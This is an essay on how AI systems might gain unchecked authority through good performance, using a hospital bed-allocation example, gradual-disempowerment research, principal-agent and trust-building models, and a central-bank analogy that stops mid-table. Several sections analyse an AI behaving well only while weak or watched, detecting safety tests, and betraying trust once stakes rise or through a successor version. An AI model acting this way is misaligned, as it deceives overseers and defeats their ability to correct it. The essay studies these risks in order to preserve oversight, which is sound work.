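# How AI systems could gain unchecked authority by performing well

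## How good results could free an AI system from scrutiny

An AI system could gain power because people hand it over, though most writing about AI and power deals with seizure, in which a system deceives the people who built it, escapes their control and turns on them. In a handover, the system does useful work well, and over some years people stop checking the work and give up whatever they would need to take the power back. Researchers discuss this possibility as gradual disempowerment, erosion of control or accumulated delegation. It overlaps with an older question in politics and economics about how people can keep control over an expert who knows more than they do.

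Authority is the power to make decisions that others carry out or accept. In delegation, one party (the principal) hands a decision to another (the agent) but keeps the right to take it back. Rost (2026) observes in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that existing delegation works because the principal can monitor the agent, assess its performance and revoke the arrangement. The worry is that an AI system's good performance could gradually erode all three abilities.

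### The path, in one hospital

Take an imaginary hospital that brings in an AI system to allocate beds: who gets one, on which ward, who waits in emergency, who is ready to go home. The board gives the system a mandate, meaning a written statement of what a delegated decision-maker is to achieve and may do. Cut waiting times, say, and never move an intensive-care patient without a doctor's signature. Two experienced nurses go through the allocations every morning and can reverse any of them. That is oversight: checking what an agent does, with the knowledge and power to correct or stop it. (It takes both. A nurse who can spot a bad allocation but can't change it isn't overseeing anything, and neither is one who has an override button and no idea when to press it.)

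First, the system steadily reduces waiting times at the hospital. This gives the hospital a track record, which is an observed history of the system's results that people use to predict its conduct.

Second, people come to rely on the system. Surgeons book operations assuming a bed will be available, and managers let the hospital run fuller than they would have risked before.

Third, the morning review starts to look like waste. The nurses reverse one allocation in a hundred, then one in three hundred, and the finance director asks what the hospital is paying them for. The question is fair, but reversals would fall whether the system had improved or the nurses had stopped looking. Reduced checking of a machine that has usually been right is called automation complacency, and formal models give reasons why even a careful principal would drift into it. Seeing few reversals, the board cuts the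 review to a monthly sample. It may also forbid ward managers to override the system, since one ward's override upsets everyone else's plan. Protecting a decision-maker from review, instruction or removal in this way is called insulation. It can be sensible, because a bed allocator that every senior consultant can lean on will end up serving the pushiest ones. Governments insulate central banks for a similar reason.

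Fourth, people lose the ability to check the system. The nurses retire, and nobody trains successors for a job that no longer exists. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that long use of AI systems wears down the attention and judgement needed to supervise them. They connect this to what Bainbridge (1983) called the irony of automation: the more a system can do, the less ready its operator is when it fails. The paper is a position paper, and the studies it collects are mostly about individuals, such as software developers who no longer know the code they review. Whether institutions lose skills in the same way is a separate question.

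Finally, withdrawing the system becomes too disruptive. The hospital is now so full that only the system can manage it, and switching it off would mean cancelled operations and patients on trolleys in corridors. The board still has formal authority, the legal right to decide, but it has lost real authority, which is effective control over the decision. The system now has unchecked authority, meaning authority that nobody outside it can in practice review, correct or withdraw.

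*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a much higher bar for permanent disempowerment than losing authority in practice. People must lose their influence and permanently lack any realistic means of restoring it, so dependence, temporary delegation, and an interruption of control that eventually ends don't qualify on their own. The paper puts human agency on a scale from 0 to 1 and distinguishes a low score at one moment from losing agency for good. The imaginary hospital has a low score, but it could get its authority back by hiring bed managers from the next town and putting up with two bad years. If every hospital in the country had followed the same path with the same system, it couldn't hire replacements from any of them.

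### Three ways it could be going wrong

The five steps in that story could happen even if the system were neither malicious nor mistaken. They are compatible with at least three different problems, which differ in what the missing checks would have revealed.

Even a system with no harmful aim may make errors that nobody is left to notice. Suppose it counts each discharge as a success and sends frail patients home a day early, and the ones who get worse go to a different hospital. The waiting-time figures would look excellent, but a nurse who knew the wards and phoned around would probably have caught the problem within a month or two.

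A system may also behave well only while it is weak or being watched. Bostrom (2014) named this the treacherous turn in *Superintelligence*. The AI cooperates while it is weak, cooperates more as it gets smarter, and then, once strong enough, acts on its own goals without warning. His scenario begins with years of ordinary automation, in which smarter driverless cars crash less and smarter military robots cause less collateral damage. People conclude from this real data that smarter AI is safer, then apply that conclusion to a system for which it is false.

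Bostrom doesn't think this requires a long deception. He imagines an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first the only available means are the ones the sponsor would want, so it gives helpful answers and makes money, until it becomes capable enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would do the job better. The good record was perfectly genuine. It was a record of what the system does when it has few options, and going over the results more carefully would not have turned up anything wrong. (A bed allocator is an unlikely candidate. This is a thought experiment about far more capable systems, and it establishes a possibility, with no estimate of how likely it is.)

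In the remaining case the authority goes to people. The supplier or an official at the health ministry can adjust how the system weighs a private patient against a public one, while the board thinks it has delegated to a machine. Neither the supplier nor the official has to face the patients. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, warn that AI systems can "mask where control truly resides", and that providers may keep more influence than they publicly admit while the people operating the systems take the blame for failures. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, quotes one who imagines people delegating more and more to the same AI tools from the top two companies, which raises the influence of whoever owns the tools. An audit might find every bed allocation defensible without revealing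 who controls the system, so the auditor would also have to ask who can change the settings.

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) also distinguishes people who use AI to seize power from AI systems that seize it themselves. The distinction matters because the two problems have few remedies in common. A board that has removed its checks on an AI system may be unable to tell which problem it has, because it would need those checks to find out.

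### What AI researchers have argued

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest statement of this argument. Its central claim is that humans could lose their influence "without any coordinated power-seeking" by AI. It argues that economies, states and cultures now serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems can't run without people. States, for example, need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, any of whom may refuse. If human labour and thought were no longer needed, the paper argues, the systems would stop depending on people, and deliberate steering would weaken too.

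Kulveit and colleagues link good performance to weaker oversight through competition, since firms that insist on strict human oversight fall behind firms that don't. They also describe anticipatory disinvestment, in which people stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over. In the hospital example, the loss of skill would begin before the cuts, as student nurses avoid bed management because they have read that a machine will take it over. For governments, they describe a state with less crime, less petty corruption and better services, which might look "highly efficient and even benevolent". Its oversight boards still exist but struggle to control anything, and reviewing a decision made by AI may require more AI.

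This is an argument from incentives, and the closest it comes to evidence is an analogy with states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can ignore them more. Unlike the hospital, which stops checking because it has come to trust the system, a manager in Kulveit and colleagues' account may distrust the AI and still have to adopt it because a rival has. If they are right, teaching people to be more vigilant will not help much.

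*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) discusses the same problem in a few paragraphs headed "Erosion of Control". In its scenario, AI systems start with emails, go on to supervise departments, and end up running supply chains that no human could. Each gain in speed makes more AI necessary just to keep pace. People lose the skills they would need to take back control, and stopping the systems would cut off their livelihoods. This happens through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions" rather than a coup. The paper compares the systems to power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense harm. The comparison seems less gloomy than intended, because societies can't do without the grid but still license, inspect and fine the companies that run it. The erosion would be as complete as the paper suggests only if people lost the means of correcting AI systems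 as well as the option of switching them off, and the paper mostly asserts that they would.

Earp and colleagues suggest that if an AI system consistently shows high competence, its users may begin to defer to it, giving it an informal authority that no one granted. They imagine an AI teacher who explains things well, slows down when pupils look confused and is kind to the insecure ones. When it tells the class to hand in their homework, pupils and parents may come to feel that the pupils ought to obey. Earp and colleagues also suggest that the opposite could happen, and people may refuse to hand over high-stakes decisions however capable the AI looks, out of fear or a sense that technology should serve. They don't settle which prediction is right, and doing so probably requires empirical evidence.

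*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, cautions that deference isn't the same as disempowerment. Children defer to their parents, and adults sometimes choose to let someone else decide. But the study also points out that workers will probably face competition from teams of humans and AI before they face AI alone. If the humans on those teams have given up their own judgement and the teams still win because they are faster, the habit of deferring to AI will spread.

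None of these sources measures how far anyone has gone toward freeing AI systems from scrutiny. *Gradual disempowerment*, a survey of the problem by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, says the likelihood of any of this is very uncertain. It also gives an awkward example for anyone arguing for human oversight, in which a corporate board overrules its AI and the share price plummets because the AI had the better strategy.

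### Why not welcome it?

In that example the AI was right. If a system allocates beds better than the nurses did, some patients who would have died are alive, and anyone who wants to return the decision to the nurses should have to justify that to those patients. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the players train and who plays where, with their consent and for their good. It would be odd to say that this coach disempowers the team.

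Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, considers the extreme case of a friendly superintelligence that nobody could remove. A standard objection draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, for whom freedom means having no master, even a lenient one. On this view, the superintelligence would dominate people simply by being able to interfere with them. Luck responds that the same reasoning implies people should want God not to exist, so anyone who would be glad if God existed has to reject one of the argument's premises.

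That may well work against its target. But the God in Luck's comparison is good by definition, whereas people have to check whether an AI system is good. "Authority that delivers should be welcomed" depends on somebody being able to tell whether it is still delivering, and in the hospital, after the nurses have gone, the waiting-time figures may well come from the system itself. Rost makes a related point about the philosopher Joseph Raz, whose theory of authority is among the most favourable to experts. On Raz's view, people needn't follow an authority's reasoning so long as they can judge its track record independently.

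In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf (1998) finds two kinds of legitimacy in Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. "By the people" is input legitimacy, which means decisions are binding because they come from the preferences of the people they bind. "For the people" is output legitimacy, which the bed system has plenty of. In its plain sense, output legitimacy means people accept an authority because of its results, no matter who chose it or how it decides.

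Scharpf himself asks for more than good results. His *Problem Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* (2006) warns against equating output legitimacy with satisfaction. Questions of legitimacy come up when a decision goes against somebody. If an AI system cancels a patient's operation, he will ask what right it had to do so, and a good average wait doesn't answer his question. Structures and procedures that generally keep decisions directed at the common interest could answer it. These include accountability, which is a duty to explain decisions to someone who can impose consequences. Scharpf also denies that strength on the output side can fully make up for a deficit on the input side. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) applies much the same thought to AI, objecting that treating a system as legitimate because it is well aligned "mistakes performance for authorization".

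Good results don't settle who should decide, but checking a system takes effort every year, and the benefit is mostly invisible. Imagine two hospitals with identical waiting times, only one of which can still overrule its AI system. They look the same until a new disease arrives, the system's supplier changes hands, or someone notices how frail patients are faring. The ability to correct a mistake is a kind of insurance, and a reasonable person could think it worth the effort for criminal sentences but not for hospital beds. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) suggests that the boundary of human authority should stay where it is as AI grows more capable, and that engineers should make that authority easier to exercise. That seems right as an aim, though the paper labels it as opinion.

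### Where evidence can come from

Highly capable AI systems have been in use for only a few years, and the later steps of the path could take much longer. But people have handed authority to good performers before, including central bankers, doctors and public officials, and enough time has passed to see who could still correct them. The parallel is loose because those performers were human, eventually retired, and did work that other people could more or less follow. Rost argues that the usual checks on experts all depend on experts thinking roughly like the people around them, and that without this likeness, checks that normally back each other up would fail together.

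Other kinds of evidence have different gaps. A formal model shows what follows if someone delegating to an AI system reasons in a certain way, but not how often people reason that way. Experiments can establish that a reliable machine causes people to look less carefully, but they usually last only hours and have low stakes. Usage records capture what people do with present systems, but seldom why. Surveys and votes record which trade-offs people say they would accept, but people who would reject an entire trade-off in a questionnaire might still accept it in small steps.

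## Formal models of trust and checking

The board in the hospital example cut its morning review because the nurses had almost stopped finding mistakes. Under one standard economic model of delegation, this was a sensible decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why people with the legal right to decide so often approve whatever a subordinate proposes, as a company board does with its managers or a thesis supervisor with a student. Its explanation is that checking takes effort, and the better the subordinate is, the less there is to gain from checking.

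### Why a better agent gets less checking

In the model, a principal must choose one project from several that look identical until somebody investigates. (In the hospital example, a project is one day's bed plan.) The best project is worth B to her, and at least one is so bad that she would rather do nothing than pick at random. The agent investigates and, with probability e, finds out what every project is worth, so e measures its competence. If it finds out, it recommends the project it prefers, which on average gives the principal a share α of the benefit B. If α is 1, they want the same thing.

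The principal can investigate too. With probability E she learns everything and takes the project that suits her best, whatever the agent recommended. Otherwise she approves the recommendation, since a project worth αB is still better than none. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping. When it happens, the agent has real authority, though the principal keeps all her formal authority.

Checking gets steadily more expensive the more of it she does. A simple cost with that property is cE²/2, which makes her expected payoff

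E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − cE²/2

The first term covers the times she finds out for herself, the second covers the times she relies on the agent, and the third is the cost of checking. Raising E slightly swaps a payoff of eαB for a payoff of B, so it gains her (1 − αe)B per unit of checking. The extra cost per unit is cE. She should keep going until the two are equal, which happens at

E = (1 − αe)B / c

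The best amount of checking therefore falls as the agent becomes more competent and as its aims come closer to hers. Setting B and c to 1 gives a numerical example.

| Situation | Competence e | Believed α | True α | Checking E | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre agent | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Excellent agent | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| Competent agent, trusted too much | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
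| Same agent, judged correctly | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

A board that moves from the mediocre agent to the excellent one cuts its checking by six-sevenths and is much better off. If it has misjudged the agent's aims, it expects a payoff of 0.91 but gets 0.52, when proper checking would have given it 0.61. The loss from a mistake is half the square of the error in E, so small misjudgements reduce the payoff very little. Believing α is 0.95 when it is 0.90 lowers the payoff by about 0.001. Trust can therefore become fairly inaccurate before anyone has a financial reason to correct it.

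In the simplest version of the model, α is the chance that principal and agent favour the same project, and the principal overrules the agent when both have investigated and they disagree. That happens in a fraction E·e·(1 − α) of decisions. The trusting board expects to reverse about one plan in 216, but if α is really 0.5, it will reverse about one in 22. Anyone counting reversals should notice the mistake from this tenfold difference. But the number of reversals also falls when E falls, which was the problem with the nurses' figures, so the board has to divide the reversals by the number of plans the nurses actually investigated.

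The model also leaves out an important effect, which is that checking can get harder through disuse, as it did in the hospital when the nurses retired. Suppose that after some years of neglect the cost c has risen from 1 to 4, and the board then learns that α is 0.5. Even with this knowledge, the best it can do is check 13% of the time, for a payoff of 0.51. That is slightly worse than its payoff when it was wrong about the agent and c was still 1.

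Aghion and Tirole find several other conditions that give a subordinate real authority, and most of them apply to AI systems with little adjustment. One is an overloaded supervisor. If ten agents share one supervisor's attention, each gets a tenth of the checking in the formula above, so ten mediocre systems under one person each get less scrutiny (0.07) than a single excellent one would. Splitting the benefit among several owners also reduces checking, because each hopes another will do it. Two equal owners have a 45% chance between them of finding out what the mediocre agent is doing, compared with 70% for a single owner. With ten owners, the chance is about 37%.

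Urgency can also lead a principal to approve plans without checking them. Suppose a plan sits idle while she investigates, and she finds the right answer at a constant rate, taking an hour on average. Each hour of delay loses the share α of the full value that she could already be getting, while a better plan would add (1 − α) per hour for as long as the plan stays useful. Ignoring discounting, she should approve at once if the useful life is shorter than α/(1 − α) hours, which is an hour and a half when α is 0.6 and nineteen hours when it is 0.95. At 0.95, even a careful principal would approve without checking nearly everything that an emergency department has to decide in a day.

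Aghion and Tirole consider a principal who lets the agent go ahead and can stop it later at some loss to herself, as a legislature can impeach a president. She will step in only when the damage from the agent's actions exceeds that loss. By the last step of the hospital's path, taking authority back would cause a very large loss, so the board will tolerate any mistake that does less damage. As the hospital's dependence grows each year, it becomes reasonable for the board to tolerate larger mistakes.

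### The case for checking lightly

So far the agent's competence has been fixed, but the paper is mostly about the case where it depends on effort. Aghion and Tirole's agent has to work to find out what the projects are worth, and it does so because it hopes to get its favourite one chosen. If the principal overrules it whenever she knows enough to, that work is often wasted. The agent therefore makes less effort as the principal checks more, that is, as E rises.

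The effect can be large enough that the principal would do better if she could commit to never checking. Suppose α is 0.6, the cost of checking is doubled, and the agent's competence is 0.9 when nobody interferes and falls in proportion as E rises. If each side does what is best for it given what the other is doing, the principal checks 32% of the time, the agent's competence drops to 0.62, and she gets 0.47. She would get 0.54 if she could promise never to check, but the promise isn't believable because she'll want to look once the agent has done the work. Aghion and Tirole remark in a footnote that she'd be better off committing herself to playing golf, if anyone would believe her. She can make a believable commitment by taking on too many subordinates, and Aghion and Tirole conclude that a well-run organisation always keeps its bosses somewhat overloaded.

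This is a serious argument for insulation, and it probably explains much of how good managers treat good staff. A patient boss can also build a reputation for overruling people only when it matters, which preserves their initiative and keeps her in control of the decisions she cares about.

It is doubtful how much of this applies to an AI system. An AI system that assigns hospital beds will compute tomorrow's plan just as thoroughly if a nurse reversed today's. Interference may cause other problems, but those can be handled with rules about who may override the system and when, without keeping people uninformed.

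One of the paper's less-quoted results seems more relevant. An agent may know something that would make the principal's own investigation easier. In the model, it will tell her only if the share of its own benefit that it keeps when she gets her way is larger than e, its chance of finding its favourite project unaided. A highly competent agent whose aims differ from the principal's therefore gains the most from keeping her uninformed. The result implies that competence doesn't make an agent more forthcoming, but not that any AI system has such aims.

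### When the person is the one who slackens

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, rebuilt the model to include both a human agent and an AI. The principal gives one of them the final say. The AI identifies the principal's best project with a known probability and without effort. The human has to work, and that work makes a difference only when the AI finds nothing or the human has the authority to ignore it. The initiative problem therefore moves to the human, who tries less as the AI becomes more reliable, and least when the AI has the final say. Athey and colleagues describe this as falling "asleep at the wheel".

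In the simplest example, a better AI can leave the principal worse off. Without an AI, the human always finds out what the projects are worth, and the human's choices give the principal a payoff of 0.9. If she brings in an AI that knows the answer 44% of the time and gives it the final say, the human's effort drops so far that her payoff falls to 0.72. It returns to 0.9 only when the AI is right about 89% of the time. Giving the human the final say instead hardly changes these figures. The assumption that the human always finds the answer without an AI is generous, and the loss would be smaller or disappear if the human were less diligent to begin with or reduced their effort less in response to the AI.

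Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation might deliberately use a less reliable AI than it could get, or one biased in ways its staff dislike, so that they stay alert. Even if no organisation does this, the model gives a reason for automation complacency other than laziness. As the AI becomes more reliable, a person's effort is less likely to matter, so making less effort is a correct response. Whether real people respond this way has to be tested in experiments on supervisors of reliable machines.

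The AI in this model has no aims of its own and gives the principal what she wants whenever it knows the answer. Everyone also knows exactly how reliable it is, so the principal can anticipate the human's slackening and choose accordingly. A real board has to estimate that reliability, usually from the AI's track record.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the nurses check 300 allocations and find nothing wrong. If the system failed independently at a constant rate p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^300, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 1%. More generally, the rule of three states that if there are no failures in n trials, the failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and lowering it to one in a million takes about three million.

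Rare failures matter when they are severe. If one in a thousand of the excellent agent's decisions harmed the hospital a hundred times as much as a good plan helps it, the agent's average α would drop from 0.95 to 0.85, with e still at 0.95. The right amount of checking would nearly double, from 0.10 to 0.19. The hospital couldn't tell the two agents apart from a record of 300 clean decisions, because even the dangerous one would produce such a record about three times in four.

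In the formula, n includes only decisions that somebody examined well enough to have caught a failure. At a hundred allocations a day, a team that examines all of them reaches an n of 3,000 in a month. If the board has cut checking to one in ten because the record so far is good, it takes ten months. Meanwhile, the number of allocations that nobody has complained about keeps growing at the old rate, and people may be tempted to quote that number instead.

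The rule also assumes that future cases will resemble past ones. Three thousand allocations without a failure between April and September put no upper limit on the failure rate during a flu epidemic in January.

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) describes the track-record argument, which says that a person who meets a reliably better judge should replace their own reasons with its verdict, because mixing in their own would only lower accuracy. The argument has some merit. If a nurse is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and the system on 95%, and their mistakes are unrelated, then the system is right 83% of the time when they disagree, so a nurse who always overruled it would do harm.

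Lange thinks the argument wrongly assumes that the person's own reasons add nothing. Users may suppose that a system with an impressive record has already considered whatever they know, and the system doesn't hesitate or contradict itself as a human expert might when facing a question beyond their expertise. Lange proposes that people defer by default but hold back when the question falls outside the area where the system has proved itself, when there are signs of recurring error, when another good judge disagrees, or when they know something the system probably didn't consider. The last condition applies to the nurse who knows that a frail patient lives alone, and she may well be able to identify many of the 17% of disagreements in which she is right. This all assumes that she is still involved and still checking the system's judgments. Someone who had deferred completely for five years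 would find it hard to tell whether there were signs of recurring error.

### Agents with a reason to behave

The rule of three assumes that failures are accidental. It works much less well for a strategic agent, one that behaves well because this currently serves it and would act otherwise given a better opportunity. Bostrom's treacherous turn is the extreme case.

Suppose the board initially thinks there is a 10% chance that its agent is strategic, and that a non-strategic agent would always produce clean work. The board then sees 300 clean tasks. By Bayes' rule, how much it should change its estimate depends on how likely a strategic agent was to produce the same record.

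If a strategic agent would slip on 1% of tasks, it had only a 4.9% chance of completing all 300 without a slip, so the board's suspicion should fall from 10% to about 0.5%. If it would slip on 0.1% of tasks, suspicion should fall only to 7.6%. If it would never slip on tasks like these, both kinds of agent were certain to produce this record, so suspicion should stay at exactly 10%, even after three million clean tasks.

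A board will usually be unsure which of these it faces. Suppose its 10% suspicion is split evenly between a careless strategic agent that slips 1% of the time and a careful one that never slips. After 300 clean tasks, the total falls to 5.5%, and more than nine-tenths of that is suspicion of the careful agent. So a long clean record rules out many bad agents, but not those best at behaving well under observation. The board also has to estimate the slip rate from something other than the record, such as knowledge of how the agent works or what it stands to gain.

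Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, explains why a bad agent could have reason to behave flawlessly. One party must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain, and the only evidence is conduct. People become credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information or doing useful services. An enemy can do this as well as a friend can, and has good reason to, because being believed will be useful later. At some point, the enemy gains more by betraying that trust than by keeping it.

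In one of Sobel's models, the stakes vary at random from one period to the next. If keeping the principal's trust is worth 50 to an enemy, and betraying her on an ordinary day is worth 10, the enemy will tell the truth on every ordinary day, for years if necessary. It will betray her when a day comes on which betrayal is worth 100. By then the principal has a lot of accurate data about how the enemy behaves, but only for stakes under 50.

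Safety tests of AI systems face this difficulty because a test is usually a low-stakes imitation of a high-stakes situation, and some models appear to detect the difference. The AI company Anthropic has reported that some of its models produce text expressing suspicion that they are being tested.

When a model says it suspects a test, that doesn't establish that the suspicion made it behave better. But a hypothetical example shows why people worry. Suppose a strategic agent misbehaves on 1% of the tasks it believes are real, and mistakes only 4% of its tests for real tasks. If it passes 300 tests, it will have taken only about 12 of them for real tasks, so the board should lower its estimate of the probability that the agent is strategic only from 10% to 9%.

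### Raising the stakes slowly

The obvious response to a bad agent that is waiting for high stakes is to start with low stakes and raise them only while things go well, as most people do with babysitters. But the promise of higher stakes also gives a bad agent a reason to wait.

Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting Small in Project Choice*, model a principal who sets the size of a project each period and an agent who either cooperates or betrays her. Cooperation benefits both of them in proportion to the project's size. Betrayal ends the relationship and gives the agent a payoff of x times the project's size, where only the agent knows x. In their worked example, a payoff next period is worth about 90% of the same payoff now. A "good" agent, meaning one whose x is below about 10.5, is then willing to cooperate forever, while any agent with a higher x will eventually betray the principal.

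With stakes of s, the agent gains x·s by betraying now. If it waits one period, it gains s for cooperating, plus about 0.905·x times the next period's stakes. It therefore waits if the stakes are about to grow by more than a factor of (x − 1)/(0.905·x). That threshold is growth of about 5% per period for an agent with an x of 20, and 6.8% for one with an x of 30. If a principal raised the stakes by 6% per period, the second agent would betray her immediately, while the loss would be small, but the first would keep cooperating. If she doubled the stakes after every good report, both would wait.

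Hua and Watson's illustrations show that a record of cooperation may be weak evidence that an agent is good if the principal doesn't know what a bad agent would wait for. The agent starts with a 38% chance of being good. In one equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour in which neither side gains by changing course alone), every bad agent betrays in the first period, so the principal can be certain after a single act of cooperation that her agent is good. In another, with the same starting chance and payoffs, no bad agent betrays until the stakes reach their maximum in period 30, so after 29 periods of cooperation the chance that the agent is good is still 38%.

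If betrayal would do relatively little harm to the person relying on the agents, the equilibrium she likes best is one where bad agents keep working until nearly the end, because she benefits from their work in the meantime. If betrayal would do her great harm, she wants them exposed at the start. I suspect few hospital boards have considered which case applies to them.

The equilibrium with early exposure works only if the principal keeps raising the stakes slowly, even after she is sure of her agent. She is sure after one clean period, and then she wants to jump straight to the maximum. If bad agents can foresee that, they will cooperate once and betray her in the second period, when everything is at stake. Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* finds that good and bad partners separate quickly under the most efficient arrangements, and contrasts this with what happens under a strong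 test of whether the partners would want to renegotiate. When Hua and Watson let the principal revise the plan as she goes, the stakes start small and climb gradually to the maximum. Cooperation with good agents remains possible however many bad ones there are, but it is delayed.

A rising schedule can also be meant to keep a biased partner communicating honestly for as long as possible, since both sides gain while the honesty lasts. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, study an adviser who doesn't know whether the person taking the advice shares the adviser's aims. The larger the possible conflict between them, the smaller the first stakes should be and the faster they should grow afterwards. The partner's good conduct is then partly a product of the schedule, and would be poor evidence of how the partner will behave in the last period, when there are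 no larger stakes to wait for.

Starting too small doesn't work either. In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016) had students play a two-stage game in which each player could keep some tokens or give the other player three times as many. When the players chose how to divide the stakes between the stages, they drifted towards putting a little over a third in the first, which was also roughly the division that earned them most. With much less than that in the first stage, players give up so little by cooperating that selfish ones do it too, so cooperation is no longer evidence of a player's motives. This suggests that a trial on trivial tasks gives almost no evidence about an AI system's aims, however many tasks it includes. But the students played for small sums over two stages, so the one-third figure isn't a reliable guide to other settings.

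All of these models give the agent a single career, which fits AI systems poorly. If a hospital replaces its system every year, a system that cared only about its own time in the job would have little reason to delay betrayal. In Hua and Watson's model, greater impatience makes bad agents betray at lower stakes. But a system that cared about an outcome in the world, and expected its successor to care about the same one, could behave perfectly throughout its service and leave the betrayal to a later version. The board would see several systems in a row with excellent records, and would probably give each new one a little more authority than the last.

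## How central banks gained independence and stayed answerable

Aghion and Tirole's principal would gain by promising not to interfere with her agent, but nobody would believe the promise. Governments have had a similar problem with monetary policy, so most now have laws that give a central bank, such as the US Federal Reserve (the Fed), the power to set short-term interest rates and make it hard for the government to reverse any single decision. Those rates affect how much people borrow and spend, and so how fast prices rise. Central banks are probably the best-recorded case of politicians giving experts a large power and mostly not interfering. The record includes a long run of success and two serious failures.

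### Why a government would tie its own hands

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott (1977) and Robert Barro and David Gordon (1983) described a problem that arises even when a government means well and deceives nobody. Employers and workers agree on wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour is cheap, so firms hire more people and the government looks good.

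Suppose each percentage point of unexpected inflation is worth 4 to the government because it raises employment, and inflation of π percent does harm of π²/2. If everyone expects zero inflation, the government's best choice is 4%, which brings a gain of 16 and harm of 8. But wage-setters can work this out too, so they expect 4%. Inflation of 4% then creates no extra jobs and still does harm of 8. Cutting inflation to zero would be worse, because prices would rise 4 points less than expected and the resulting job losses would do harm of 16. The country is therefore stuck with 4% inflation, while a government that could bind itself to zero would avoid this loss.

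Kenneth Rogoff (1985) proposed giving the decision to someone who dislikes inflation more than the public does. If a central banker counts the harm from inflation four times as heavily as the public, the banker's best choice is 1%. Wage-setters then expect 1%, and the harm as the public measures it falls from 8 to 0.5. But the government will want to fire this banker every year, because once wages have been agreed on the basis of 1%, a jump to 4% would bring a net gain of 4 instead of a loss of 0.5. The scheme therefore works only if the banker is hard to remove. Such a banker also does less to protect jobs in a recession, so Rogoff wanted someone stricter than the public but not indifferent to unemployment.

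Rogoff's argument doesn't require the banker to be cleverer than the finance minister. His government stops interfering because it knows its own temptation, whereas the hospital board stopped because its system performed well. The argument supports insulation only where the principal has such a temptation, and only for the decisions that temptation affects. Some people doubt that central bankers feel the temptation at all. Alan Blinder, the Fed's vice chair in the mid-1990s, later wrote that he had never come across it there.

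The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026) recounts how the Continental Congress printed so much money to pay for the Revolutionary War that its currency became nearly worthless. Congress then turned to a new bank whose directors answered only to private shareholders, limiting its own power two centuries before anyone wrote down the model.

### Independence earned and independence granted

Some central banks got their real authority from results. A 1957 law freed Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, from government instructions. Parliament could have repealed that law by an ordinary majority in any year, but it never did. German inflation averaged 3.0% a year between 1955 and 1988, and because Germans remembered the hyperinflation of 1923, a government that interfered with the bank would probably have lost votes.

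The Fed is a cleaner comparison, because its real authority changed a great deal while its legal protections hardly changed. Arthur Burns, who chaired it from 1970 to 1978, had much the same job security as his successors, yet he gave way when President Nixon wanted low interest rates before the 1972 election. Paul Volcker took over in August 1979, with inflation near 12%, and let short-term interest rates reach about 20%. Unemployment rose to 10.8% in late 1982, and farmers drove tractors to the Fed's headquarters in protest, but by the end of 1983 inflation was below 4%. Donald Kohn (2026), who worked with Volcker and later became the Fed's vice chair, recalled in a lecture that Volcker held often uncomfortable meetings with the people whom high rates hurt most.

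This gap between law and practice is common. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, who built an early index of central bank independence, observed that a bank's actual independence also depends on informal arrangements, the quality of its research department and the personalities of a few key people. They found that in developing countries the wording of the law was a poor guide to inflation, and that how often a country replaced its central bank governor was a better one.

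Other central banks received independence before they had earned it. In 1989 New Zealand, where inflation had averaged 7.6% a year since 1955, passed a law under which the finance minister and the central bank governor signed a public agreement on an inflation target, at first 0 to 2%. The minister could dismiss a governor whose poor performance caused inflation to miss the target. In Britain, Gordon Brown announced the Bank of England's independence five days after the May 1997 election. The European Central Bank opened in 1998 with no record, under a treaty that can be changed only if every member state agrees.

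Politicians who granted independence on a promise tended to write down the terms. New Zealand and Britain each specified a number for inflation, and a procedure for when the bank missed it. The Fed had built its standing through results, and it announced no numerical target until 2012, when it chose one for itself. (The European Central Bank spoils the pattern. It also chose its own number, and it probably has the strongest legal protection of them all.)

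### Whether independence lowers inflation

The best-known evidence comes from Alesina and Summers's *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), which compared 16 rich countries. It scored each central bank from 1 to 4 on matters such as who appoints and dismisses the governor, whether government officials sit on its board, and whether it must finance the government's deficit. It then plotted the scores against average inflation from 1955 to 1988.

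| Country | Independence score | Average inflation, 1955–88 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 4 | 3.0% |
| United States | 3.5 | 4.1% |
| Japan | 2.5 | 4.9% |
| Belgium | 2 | 4.1% |
| France | 2 | 6.1% |
| Spain | 1.5 | 8.5% |
| New Zealand | 1 | 7.6% |

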